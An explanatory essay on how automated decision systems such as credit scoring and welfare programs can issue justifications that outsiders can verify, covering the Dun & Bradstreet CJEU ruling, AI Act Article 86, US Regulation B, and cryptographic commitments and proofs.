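# How an automated decision system can justify its own outputs in a form others can check

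## What a checkable justification is

An automated decision system uses information about a person to make a decision about them. Governments and companies use such systems to approve loans, choose tax returns for audit, settle welfare claims and grant visas. Most of these systems issue little besides a result. Some also issue a justification, which is information meant to show that the result meets a stated standard, such as following from the published rules. A justification is checkable when someone who does not trust the organisation running the system can test it. Whoever tests it is called the verifier, and often does so by running a small program, called the checker, that accepts or rejects the justification.

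In September 2012, Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten wrote two posts about accountable algorithms on Freedom to Tinker, the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. The first, *Accountable Algorithms*, distinguishes transparency, which means that the public knows what the algorithm is, from accountability, which means that the public can check whether officials executed it correctly in a particular case. *Accountable Algorithms: An Example*, published a day later, defines an algorithm as accountable if a "skeptical member of the public" can verify after a particular run that its output was correct.

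A decision is easy to check if the rule is public and involves no chance, and everyone knows the inputs, because a sceptic can simply run the rule again. Randomness and legitimate secrets make checking harder. Felten's example was an airport that picks 5% of travellers at random for an extra search. A traveller who is searched cannot tell whether the cause was chance or an officer's dislike. Under Felten's scheme, the security agency starts the day by publishing a commitment, a short value that binds it to a secret number without revealing that number. Officials then roll dice in public, and the secret number and the dice roll together determine who is searched. In the evening the agency reveals its secret number, and any traveller can redo the calculation for their own name. The check comes too late to prevent a biased search, but a traveller who finds a mismatch can prove to everyone else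 that the agency did not follow the scheme.

One reader of the blog objected that people who distrust the algorithm will also distrust the accountability mechanism. Felten answered that any member of the public can check for themselves, and can also check someone else's claim to have caught the authorities cheating. Most people don't need to, because a systematic deviation will probably come to light if enough people check. That answer works only where outsiders have the evidence and the skill to use it, and the organisation that holds the evidence often has reasons to withhold it.

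### The parties and their interests

The operator is the agency or company that runs the system. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) lists respectable reasons for an operator's secrecy. Tax cheats who know which entries trigger an audit will change those entries. A lender has trade secrets to protect, and its files hold other people's financial data, which the law may forbid it to disclose. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes the relation between an operator and a person who contests a decision as adversarial. The operator may also have a less respectable reason for secrecy, which is to mask an error that can damage public trust in it or expose it to liability if discovered.

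The decision subject, the person the system decides about, wants to know whether the decision is right and to have it reversed if it is wrong. This person usually has the least information. In the talk *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll points out that the algorithm or some of its inputs may be secret, and perhaps nobody has described the process precisely.

An auditor has more access but little assurance that the rule the operator hands over is the one it used on actual people. Decision subjects cannot replace the auditor by each checking their own case. Kroll and colleagues observe that these checks miss departures from the rule that favour the person checking, as well as discrimination, which shows only when someone compares many cases. A court comes last and needs evidence that already exists by the time of the dispute. It often has to apply a statute that legislators deliberately left vague.

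*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), a paper on what a record of a decision must preserve, quotes a definition of accountability by Bovens that fits all of these relations. Under this definition, an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Because the operator may face consequences, nobody can take its own account on trust.

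### Four claims about one refusal

Suppose a city pays a housing supplement to residents whose net income averaged at most €1,400 a month over the past three months. Ana applies, a program processes her file, and the city sends her a refusal letter whose only stated reason is that her income is too high. The written policy is the specification, which states exactly what the system is supposed to do, and the program is the decision rule, which turns Ana's data into an answer. A justification for the refusal might support any of four claims.

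1. Execution: the city ran this program on these data, and the program returned a refusal.
2. Correctness: a refusal is the right answer under the written policy.
3. Faithfulness: the reason in the letter is the reason that produced the refusal.
4. Legitimacy: the policy itself is lawful and fair.

A program can be executed as claimed and still give an incorrect result. Suppose Ana earns €1,650 gross and €1,310 net, and a programmer's mistake makes the program read the gross figure instead of the net. The city can prove that it ran this program on her file, but she is still entitled to the money. Kroll and colleagues describe a much more serious case, in which regulators approved a radiation machine based on the manufacturer's claims. A subtle software bug allowed unsafe doses, leading to six accidents and three deaths. A mathematical proof that the program meets its specification would rule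 out mistakes of this kind, but not bad data. If Ana's employer reported the wrong salary, a program that meets its specification could still make the wrong decision about her.

Now suppose Ana's net income is €1,520, so the refusal is correct. But the program rejects every claim from certain postcodes as a fraud risk before it tests income, and Ana lives in one of them, so it never tested hers. The city did run this program on her data, the policy does require a refusal, and the letter's sentence about her income is true. But the city would also have refused her at €900, and nothing in the letter would lead her to suspect that. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, describe a similar case in hiring. A company's software rejects applicants from outside an affluent neighbourhood. The company says this supports the local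 economy, but the address filter serves to keep out poorer or ethnically more diverse candidates. They call a justification like this strategic, because the issuer picks reasons the recipient will accept instead of the true ones.

Without the postcode filter, the letter would be faithful, because income alone would have produced the refusal. The policy could still be unlawful, for example if it counts a disability allowance as income where a national statute forbids this. Checking the program against the policy cannot reveal this, because the fault is in the policy. A similar problem arises in the case of Kyle Behm, which Huang and Grote discuss. Behm, who has bipolar disorder, was the rejected applicant in a discrimination suit over employers' use of personality tests to screen people for low-skill service jobs. If he would have had an interview with a better test score, then the low score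 is an accurate reason for the rejection. But whether an employer may act on that reason depends on whether his illness caused the low score and whether it has any bearing on the work.

Even a good policy may not be followed, so publishing a lawful rule does not show that officials applied it in Ana's case. Kroll and colleagues therefore treat procedural regularity, the assurance that every case was decided under the same rule, fixed in advance, as a baseline requirement. They add that this assurance does not establish whether the rule is good policy.

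The four claims need different verifiers. A machine can check execution, which is a fact about a computation. It can also check correctness if somebody has written the specification exactly enough, but statutes are seldom that exact. Courts and legislatures judge legitimacy. Faithfulness is harder to check for some decision rules than for others. If a program applies a few written conditions, an inspector with access to it can see which condition led to a refusal. But if the rule is a model learned from thousands of past cases, there may be no short list of reasons for a letter to match.

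### Justification, explanation and source code

An explanation describes how or why an output came about, but it need not show that the output was right. If a bank tells an applicant how much two past defaults raised her risk score and how much a steady job lowered it, she learns something about the calculation but not whether a loan should depend on it. Tajouri and colleagues distinguish explanation from justification by purpose: an explanation recounts what happened in the decision process so that the recipient understands it, while a justification offers reasons for finding the decision acceptable.

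Hénin and Le Métayer hold that a justification must refer to something outside the system, such as a legal or ethical norm. Tajouri and colleagues later dropped this condition and instead consider whether the recipient can be brought to agree through argument. The older view is more useful for a justification that others are to check, because a checker needs a standard to compare the output with. Agreement doesn't provide one, since people can agree to a false account, as the hiring example shows.

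A system can also justify an output without explaining how it produced it. If the city proves that Ana's payslips average €1,520 and that the policy's limit is €1,400, it has justified the refusal without describing any step of its program.

Kroll and colleagues argue that publishing a system's source code, many people's first proposal, is often neither necessary nor sufficient. Most people cannot read code, and experts miss things. The Heartbleed flaw, a common programming error that put most internet users at risk, went unnoticed for two years in code that anyone could inspect. With machine learning, the published code may contain only the learning method, while the rule that decides cases is in the numbers the method produced. Code that draws random numbers gives a different result on each run, so an outsider who reruns it learns little about the original draw. Even with the complete code,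 an applicant has no evidence that the operator used it in her case.

By Rice's theorem, no procedure can determine for every possible program whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. Outsiders therefore cannot count on establishing what they need to know about an arbitrary finished program, however good their tools. Kroll and colleagues advise designing the system from the start to produce the evidence. With such a design, disclosure is often unnecessary, because an operator can publish a commitment to a secret program and later prove facts about what that program did.

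### Does contesting a decision require an explanation?

Several writers hold that the law should ask for justifications and care much less about explanations. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) applies this view to credit scoring, using a distinction from the philosophy of science. The context of discovery is how someone arrived at a conclusion, and the context of justification is what can be said in its support. Górski argues that people expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant provisions and an argument connecting them, not a record of neuron firings or wandering thoughts. A bank that relies on a credit score should meet the same expectation, much as a judge who relies on an expert witness must do more than note that the expert testified. Górski also reports that lawyers who saw the output of standard explanation tools were unsure how to interpret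 it. Giving a consumer a list of numerical weights formally complies with the law but provides no argument the consumer can use against the bank.

The philosophers Muralidharan and Savulescu argue similarly, on ethical grounds, that an algorithm that can help people understand why its decision is correct better serves procedural fairness, trust and the ability to contest the decision than one whose inner workings are open to inspection. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, hold that people who want to contest a decision need to see its rationale as well as the system.

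One argument for explaining decisions is that a person cannot contest a decision without knowing how the operator reached it. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), an analysis of public submissions on the subject, states that "Contestability requires an explanation". *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) finds the same link in European regulation, which can be read as providing for explanations so that people can contest decisions, although it gives engineers no guidance on how to build explanations or ways to contest decisions. Huang and Grote give the example of Kenji, whom an employer's model rejects. He would have got the job with one more year of experience, but he would also have got it if he were white. An employer that may choose its own reasons will mention the experience, and its letter will be relevant, well argued and accurate as far as it goes. Kenji can make his case only with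 information about how the model responds to race.

Both sides are right about different claims. If Ana can show from her payslips that she earned €1,310 net, she can prove the decision incorrect without knowing anything about the program, so it is too strong to say that nobody can contest a decision without an explanation. To show that the city refused her because of her postcode, she does need to know how it reached the decision. A justification written to persuade her is poor evidence of that, because it can be convincing whether or not it describes how the decision was made. Górski's own proposal has this weakness, since Górski expects that language models could write the justifications from the case file and accepts that such models may state falsehoods as fact.

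Explanations provide limited grounds for challenging a decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) ranks challenges by what the challenger can show. The highest level is showing that the decision misjudges the truth about the person, below that is showing that it misjudges what the person's recorded features warrant, and lower still is showing that the model is wrong about some similar case. Standard explanations, even combined with human intuition, support only the lower-level challenges, which don't show that this decision was wrong. Other evidence can support higher-level challenges, such as the discovery that equally accurate models disagree about the case. Huang and Grote set a lower standard, under which information makes a decision contestable if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, even if it would not overturn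 the decision by itself.

### Soundness, faithfulness and two kinds of completeness

Four properties recur wherever people assess justifications. Two come from the theory of proof systems and concern the check. Here *c* is a claim, *j* is the justification that comes with it, and V(*c*, *j*) is the checker's verdict.

Soundness means that if *c* is false, the probability that V(*c*, *j*) = accept is negligible, say below 2⁻¹²⁸, whatever *j* a dishonest operator constructs. For example, if the program did not refuse Ana, the city cannot produce a proof of refusal that the checker accepts. Many practical schemes guarantee this only against operators with limited computing power, but the limit can be very high. When a reader pointed out that the airport agency might search by brute force for a convenient secret number, Felten replied, in an answer published by Princeton CITP, that a designer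 can make the search infeasible even with a million million million times the power of all the world's computers, running since the universe began.

Prover completeness means that if *c* is true, an honest operator can always compute a *j* for which V(*c*, *j*) = accept. For example, if the program did refuse Ana, the city can always prove it. Soundness and prover completeness are of little use separately, because a checker can achieve the first by rejecting everything and the second by accepting everything.

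The other two properties concern the content of the reasons. Faithfulness, one of the four claims discussed earlier, means that the stated reasons are the ones that produced the decision. For example, a letter citing Ana's income as the reason is unfaithful if the postcode filter stopped her claim.

A justification is complete when it includes every reason that mattered to the decision. Suppose the program found Ana's income too high and her period of residence too short, but the city mentioned only her income in its letter. The letter is faithful, because her income did count against her, but it is incomplete. Ana will spend months correcting her income record, only to be refused again over her residence.

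The word "completeness" has two nearly unrelated senses. Prover completeness protects an honest operator from having its proof wrongly rejected by a checker, while completeness of reasons protects the decision subject from an operator that withholds reasons. A proof system can be complete in the cryptographer's sense even if its proofs contain no reasons and show only that a certain secret program, given certain data, returned "refuse".

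Omissions are hard to catch because a checker works from what the operator has issued. In a small test of a machine-readable format for decision records, Brandes planted one defect in each of 164 copies of three invented records and ran the format's standard validation on them. The validation rejected every copy that lacked a required field and accepted all the others. It also accepted a record in which the claim, the rule, the scope, the limits and the route of challenge were all blank. Because Brandes seeded the defects by hand, the results do not show how often real records are faulty. Brandes also examined 25 real statements of reasons that online platforms had filed in an EU database after restricting content or accounts. A language model coded the statements, and Brandes checked the coding. In 18 of them, no free text gave any reason why the item fell under the rule.

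More elaborate validation would catch more blanks, but a complete and well-formed record can still be false, and such a record passed every check that Brandes devised. Proving that nobody has altered a log does not help either, because the operator may have left something out when writing it. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which some described colleagues who adjusted the content and timing of records, put events into favourable categories or falsified records. To detect this, a verifier needs evidence that the operator did not write, or could not change after learning whom the decision was about.

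## What the law requires the reasons to contain

Most laws entitle the subject of a decision to reasons, but few entitle her to evidence that the operator did not write. Of the four claims about Ana's refusal, EU and US law mainly require faithfulness, which means that the stated reasons are the real ones. They do much less to help the recipient check this.

In the EU, the main source of the duty to give reasons is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 15 gives a person subject to an automated decision a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 gives the same person, in most cases, a right to have a human review the decision, to give their side and to contest it. Scholars disagreed about whether these provisions together created a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that they do in *Dun & Bradstreet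 Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025).

### A phone contract at €10 a month

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer whom the court papers call CK. The operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency, which had judged that her finances were not good enough.

CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the decision. The company challenged the order before the Federal Administrative Court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from disclosing more than it already had. It had given her a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data about her had been "given equal weighting". In October 2019 the court found that CK could not tell from this how the company had arrived at its prediction of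 her behaviour. It concluded that the company had infringed the GDPR, or at the very least had not properly explained why it could not tell her more.

The statement about equal weighting is less informative than it sounds. Suppose a score is the average of *n* factor values, S = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)/*n*. Equal weighting means that each value is multiplied by 1/*n*, but it doesn't determine the values themselves. CK would still not know what value the company gave to her age or her address, and two people whose data are weighted in the same way can have scores at opposite ends of the scale.

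The 2019 decision became final, but the City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce it, refused. The council said the company had already done enough, although the company had given CK no new information since losing in court. CK then sued in Vienna's Administrative Court. To enforce the decision, that court had to say exactly what Dun & Bradstreet must hand over, and it appointed an expert to advise it.

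### The expert's list

The expert considered that the company had to disclose at least:

- the personal data about CK that it processed to form each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the specific value it gave her for each factor;
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value.

A person who has all four can recompute her own score. For example, an invented scorecard adds up points for three factors and refuses anyone below 50. An applicant aged 34 gets 20 points because her age falls between 30 and 39, 5 points for her district and 15 for six years at the same address. She can check that the lender has her age and district right, that it put her in the correct intervals and that the total is 40. Without the intervals, she could not check that she was put in the right ones or see how close she was to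 an interval worth more points.

This doesn't yet show that the lender used the scorecard. A company that wanted to hide its real method could make one up afterwards, because a single score gives only one equation, 20 + 5 + 15 = 40, and many other sets of points satisfy it. So the expert wanted the company to add a list of scores it had produced with the same calculation rule within six months before or after CK's. If the list includes the data behind each score, each person on it adds another equation. Three factors with five intervals each have only 15 point values in total, so an invented scorecard is unlikely to fit several hundred real cases.

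There are two difficulties. The data behind the other scores belong to other people, whom the GDPR also protects. And the company itself compiles the list, so a dishonest company could calculate false scores to match its false scorecard, unless someone else already holds the real scores.

According to the information CK received, including her score, her credit standing was very good, yet the profiling had led to her being treated as someone who could not be relied on to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court saw this as a clear sign that the information was incorrect. It reasoned that if the GDPR did not let her verify the information, the right to receive it would be "meaningless and useless", since any company could supply false information. It therefore asked the CJEU whether information counts as meaningful only if the recipient can use it to determine whether the decision was really based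 on it.

### What the CJEU decided

Jean Richard de la Tour, the Advocate General who advised the CJEU on the case, thought that the information must allow the person to verify its accuracy and to check for "an objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result. He also thought that a company need not disclose its algorithm, because someone without technical training could not understand it. A commentary published by the research programme AlgoSoc (2024) raised the question of how a company could give a short explanation in plain language that the recipient can also objectively verify. With the invented scorecard, "your district counted against you" is easy to understand, but it is consistent with a great many scorecards. The table of points would make a false account much easier to detect, but the Advocate General's reading might let a company withhold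 that sort of detail.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that CK has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. A company must explain even a complex system, but it cannot do so by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release that does not bind the Court, adds that she must also be able to understand how the company used them.

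The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be faithful, and the Court used this requirement to address the mismatch in CK's case. If Dun & Bradstreet had failed to send her the profile it made for the phone operator, she could obtain it under her right of access to her personal data. The company would also have to explain how it reached the actual result and why that result differed from the score it had given her.

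The Court did not repeat the Advocate General's requirement that CK be able to verify the explanation. It discussed verification only for her personal data, which a different part of Article 15 lets her check. She can check that the company has her date of birth right, for example. She is also entitled to a true account of how that date counted in the decision, but the judgment does not expressly entitle her to evidence that the account is true.

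The Court suggested that a national court could find it sufficient for the company to tell the person the extent to which a change in her data would have led to a different result. NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores*, a commentary on the ruling, calls this method "pragmatic-sounding". Its advantages are that it concerns her own case, requires no mathematics and reveals little of the formula. In effect, it names a pivotal condition, a fact whose change would reverse the decision.

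Such a statement is hard for its recipient to test, because it describes what the model would have done with data it never received. Suppose the city in the earlier example, whose program rejects certain postcodes before it checks income, falsely tells Ana that she would have received the supplement with an income below €1,400. She would discover the error only if her income fell below that amount and she applied again, whereas an auditor able to run the program on an altered copy of her file would find it at once. Even if the statement is true, the operator may have chosen it from several true ones. To issue such statements, a designer has to keep the exact version of the model that decided the case, since a later version may respond differently to the same change.

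The CJEU interprets EU law and leaves the dispute itself to the national court, so the Vienna court had to decide what CK would receive. The ruling did not adopt the expert's list. It shows that the formula alone would not be enough, but it does not categorically bar courts from ordering a company to disclose the factor values and intervals in a readable form.

### Trade secrets

Under a 2016 EU directive, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known in its field, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A scoring formula can easily meet these conditions. Austrian law went further and, as a rule, denied people access to their data if access would compromise a business or trade secret.

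The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out a blanket exclusion like this, because the competing interests must be weighed case by case and a member state may not fix the result in advance. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see.

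This procedure avoids the problem with the expert's comparison list, since a court can look at other people's scores without passing them on to CK. But if the court withholds the formula, the court becomes the verifier, and CK has to take its word for what the formula contains. The Vienna judges had asked whether an authority that receives the secret material must independently verify that the company's information is accurate. The CJEU answered that the authority must balance interests to decide on access, but did not expressly require it to test anything. An authority that wants to test the formula faces the auditor's problem of finding out whether the company used that formula on real people. Cryptographic proofs that keep a model secret are one technical response.

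Before this ruling, national courts had mostly protected the companies. Górski reports that courts in several EU countries declined to order disclosure that would let people recalculate their scores, but let them learn such things as the categories of data, the main factors and the model's purpose. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal required a company to disclose only aggregate weights, meaning how much each factor counts across all cases. Even accurate aggregate weights can mislead people about a particular case. In Górski's example, a model gives income half of the total weight, but credit history decides a particular case. Aggregate weights alone now seem unlikely to satisfy the CJEU, which requires an explanation of how the company obtained a specific result.

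In the case of Eric Loomis, American courts allowed the workings of COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether an offender will commit further crimes, to remain secret. According to Górski, the courts considered the program's proprietary nature a sufficient reason not to provide an explanation when the decision had a separate rationale. That approach works for a judge who has her own reasons, but it doesn't help someone like CK, whose refusal was based on the score.

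### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right that CK relied on applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. The CJEU had already broadened this category in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, by holding that an agency's score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it. But the right still doesn't cover a decision that an official reaches after real deliberation, with a computer's output as one item in the file.

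Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of those decisions. It applies when a deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system, bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She may then demand from the deployer a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

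Suppose the city replaces its program with a learned model that counts as high-risk. The city might answer a request from Ana by writing that the model rated her claim as doubtful, that an officer considered the rating together with her payslips, and that he refused the claim because her income was too high. This arguably covers both points in Article 86. Ana can check the payslips, but not which data produced the rating or whether the officer did more than follow it. The article does not expressly require the city to supply her data, the weight of any factor or a pivotal condition. It gives her less that she can check than the CJEU's reading of the GDPR does, though it applies to more people.

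The article also applies only to the extent that no other EU law grants the same right. Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring, where the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 already entitles borrowers to a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment. That explanation must include the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The duty applies if automated processing was "involved", so a lender cannot avoid it by having an employee approve the result. The directive does not define "logic", which Górski notes could mean anything from a remark that the lender used AI to a full set of formulae.

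The timetable for Article 86 is uncertain. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the EU's AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Slovenian news report *Nova pravila za umetno inteligenco*. The obligations on high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but now begin in December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and in August 2028 for the products in Annex I, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. However, *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, warns against assuming a blanket extension, since the postponement concerns Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III.

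Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, so one can argue that the right to an explanation has existed since August 2026. A deployer could reply that the postponed rules include those for classifying systems as high-risk, so the article applies to nothing until December 2027. A designer who builds in the explanations now is safe under either reading.

The wording of the GDPR itself may change. The Digital Omnibus on AI came out of a larger package that the European Commission presented in November 2025 to cut companies' compliance costs. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes that package as also covering amendments to the GDPR. Any change to the articles on automated decisions could affect how much of the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling still applies.

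### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have a more specific duty. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which implements it, normally requires a lender to notify a consumer of its decision within 30 days of her completed application. A lender that refuses must give its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she has a right to them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes an official commentary on this duty, *Comment for 1002.9*.

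According to the commentary, a lender must disclose the principal reasons for the refusal. The regulation sets no number, but more than four reasons are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. If the lender used a scoring system, it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even if the factor's connection with creditworthiness is unclear, such as the age of the applicant's car.

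The commentary also covers decisions made in stages. A lender that refuses someone because of her score must take the reasons from the scoring system. If she passes the scoring stage and an employee then turns her down, the reasons must come from the employee's review. If her score is borderline and an employee refuses her after further review, the reasons must come from both the scoring system and the review. If a single fact triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that fact, so a lender with a postcode filter like the one in Ana's case would have to name the postcode. To comply, a designer has to make the program record which stage ended each application, because nobody can tell from the final result alone.

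The law requires American lenders to give reasons that are faithful and fairly complete, but an applicant can still learn very little from them. A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against her, and the commentary allows it to write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". An applicant who has lived at the same address for nine years cannot tell from that phrase whether the lender thinks nine years is too short or recorded only two by mistake.

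She also cannot check that the listed reasons were the principal ones. The commentary accepts several methods for identifying them from a credit score. In one, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, and reports the factors on which she falls furthest short. Another uses the average among all applicants. Suppose she has 10 points for credit history and 12 for length of employment. People who only just passed average 18 and 16, so she falls short by 8 points on credit history and 4 on employment. All applicants together average 20 and 25, so her shortfalls are 10 and 13, and employment comes first. With a dozen factors and room for four, the two methods can produce different lists, and both are lawful. To check either list she would need her own points and the averages, which the lender doesn't have to give her.

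A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, fills part of the gap. A lender that used a credit score in refusing an applicant must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries about the applicant. These factors explain the score, not the lender's decision, so under the commentary they cannot replace the lender's own reasons.

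The duty to give reasons has survived two years of deregulation, though with less official support. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records that the Bureau withdrew *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) in May 2025. That circular dealt with the reasons lenders owe applicants when they use complex algorithms to make decisions. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) also lists as withdrawn a circular on the proper use of the Bureau's sample refusal forms. These withdrawals did not change the underlying rule, Regulation B. The Bureau amended it in April 2026, effective 21 July, but none of the three changes summarised in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns the statement of reasons.

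One of these changes does affect what an applicant can do with her reasons. The Bureau removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice that is neutral on its face could be unlawful because of its unequal results. For example, "length of residence" may be the true reason for a refusal and also exclude one ethnic group far more often than others. No single letter would reveal this, and someone who found the pattern by comparing thousands of letters could no longer challenge it under Regulation B's effects test. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations challenged the changes in federal court on 29 October 2026.

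Supervisors could check parts of a lending decision that applicants are unable to check themselves. In November 2026 the advocacy group Better Markets criticised new AI guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The group objected that the guidance does not address the risk of models rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). A week earlier, the group had called for independent audits of lending models.

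*What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) explains that from 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado must show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or a new account, and give them a way to correct mistakes. This data is the first item on the Vienna expert's list. An applicant could check it and find, for example, that the bank had recorded two years at her address instead of nine. She could have the error corrected, but the data would not show her how much it had affected the decision.

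## Fixing the rule and the record before deciding

Suppose Ana takes her refusal to court, and the city produces a program that has no postcode filter and refuses her on income alone. That proves little if a programmer wrote it last week. A justification has value only if the rule and the data behind it already existed, in the same form, when the operator decided. Kroll and colleagues break this requirement, procedural regularity, into four guarantees:

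- The operator used the same rule for every decision.
- It fully specified the rule, and recorded it reliably, before it knew whom the rule would affect.
- Anyone with the rule and the inputs can reproduce the decision.
- No interested party controls the random inputs, if there are any.

Guaranteeing that the rule was fixed in advance prevents an office from tailoring it to a particular person. A tax office that wants to audit a critic doesn't have to name her in its program. It can give extra weight to a postcode, a sex and a birth month, which together may single out one person, and the rule will still look general. A corrupt office could even guess what her tax return will contain before it arrives and write the rule to fit, so the office should fix the rule long before it decides anything.

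Most operators keep a log, a file that lists what the system did and when. The operator can edit this file, including its timestamps. In one account from the survey of practitioners that Brandes cites, colleagues changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards. Access controls may stop a single employee from doing this, but not the organisation that administers them.

Brandes notes that under a 2020 ruling of the US Supreme Court, judges review an agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted, and treat later grounds as suspect. Judges can apply this rule only if they can tell which grounds the agency gave at the time and which it added later.

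The rule can also change without bad intent. Many American jurisdictions require certified software in voting machines, but Kroll and colleagues report that officials have often used newer, uncertified versions to get a bug fix or an extra function. Some learned models update after every case, so the operator's description of the model is out of date as soon as it is published.

### How a commitment works

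A commitment lets an operator fix the contents of a document without revealing them yet. The operator computes a commitment and an opening key from the document, then publishes the commitment and keeps the key. Later it can reveal the document and the key, and anyone can check that they match the commitment.

A common construction uses a cryptographic hash function *H*, which turns a file of any length into a short string. For the widely used SHA-256 function, the string has 64 characters. The operator picks a long random key *k* and publishes

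*c* = *H*(*k*, *m*),

where *m* is the document. To open the commitment, it reveals *k* and *m*, and the verifier computes *H*(*k*, *m*) and compares the result with *c*.

A secure commitment is hiding, which means that nobody can learn the document from *c* alone. Without the random key, the city would be publishing a plain hash of its decision about Ana, and a neighbour could hash the words "refuse" and "grant" to see which one matched. With an unknown 256-bit key, the neighbour would have to try an impossible number of keys for each word.

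The commitment is also binding, meaning the operator cannot find a different document and key that produce the same *c*. Such pairs exist, because there are more possible files than 64-character strings, but no known method could find one in a feasible time. A city that committed to a program with a postcode filter therefore cannot later open the commitment as a program without one.

Anyone can keep a copy of a commitment, so nobody has to guard it like a paper envelope. But the operator has to publish it somewhere that establishes the date. Kroll and colleagues suggest a newspaper or the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.

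### From the committed rule to the decision

In Ana's city, their scheme would work as follows.

1. In December, before it takes applications for the new year, the city publishes *A*, a commitment to its program.
2. When Ana applies, the city publishes *B*, a commitment to the data in her file.
3. When the program has run, the city publishes *C*, a commitment to the result.
4. The city issues a zero-knowledge proof that the program in *A*, applied to the data in *B*, gives the result in *C*. The proof reveals nothing else about any of them.
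5. If Ana disputes the refusal, a court can order the city to open the commitments, behind closed doors if necessary.

The city can give Ana the opening keys to *B* and *C* so she can check that the file contains her real income and that the result matches her letter. If her neighbour's proof refers to the same *A*, the same program decided both cases. An auditor can confirm this for every applicant in the city without seeing anyone's file.

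Without the commitments, the proof would show only that some program, given some data, returns a refusal, which is true of any refusal. If the city committed to the program (*A*) but not the data (*B*), it could run the right program on altered data.

The city might also cheat by publishing commitments to two different programs in December and using whichever suits it in each case. To prevent this, the law can require a single commitment in one official place, and a verifier can reject a proof that refers to any other commitment. If the city changes its program during the year, it has to publish a new commitment and the date it takes effect.

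The scheme supports only one of the four claims about Ana's refusal, the claim about execution, so it would not reveal that the program reads her gross income by mistake.

### Bad rules and unopened commitments

The most obvious objection is that an operator can commit to a bad rule. In December, a city could commit to the program with the postcode filter, apply it to everyone throughout the following year and pass every check.

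A commitment still makes a bad rule easier to challenge. The committed program contains the filter, so a court that orders the city to open *A* will find it, and the city cannot substitute a cleaner version. The city can also prove particular facts about a program while keeping it secret. Kroll and colleagues describe a proof that a credit score would have been the same if the applicant's sex were reversed. The city could similarly run each case again with a different postcode and prove that the result is the same. Such a proof covers only the property that somebody thought to ask about.

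In *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, Goldwasser and Park (2017) apply these tools to the extreme case of a government agency that must follow a secret law. They propose a system of records that nobody can back-date, with public audits that reveal neither the records nor the rules. Citizens could then verify that the agency obeys rules they can't read, but they couldn't use cryptography to decide whether such rules are legitimate.

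Another objection is that the operator may never open the commitment. It could publish a random string that commits to nothing, or destroy the key. Observers would know that something was wrong, but not whether the operator was hiding an embarrassing rule or never had one. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an oversight body punish the operator and assume the worst about the missing contents. American courts can similarly presume that missing electronic evidence was unfavourable to a party that failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it and intended to deprive the other side of it.

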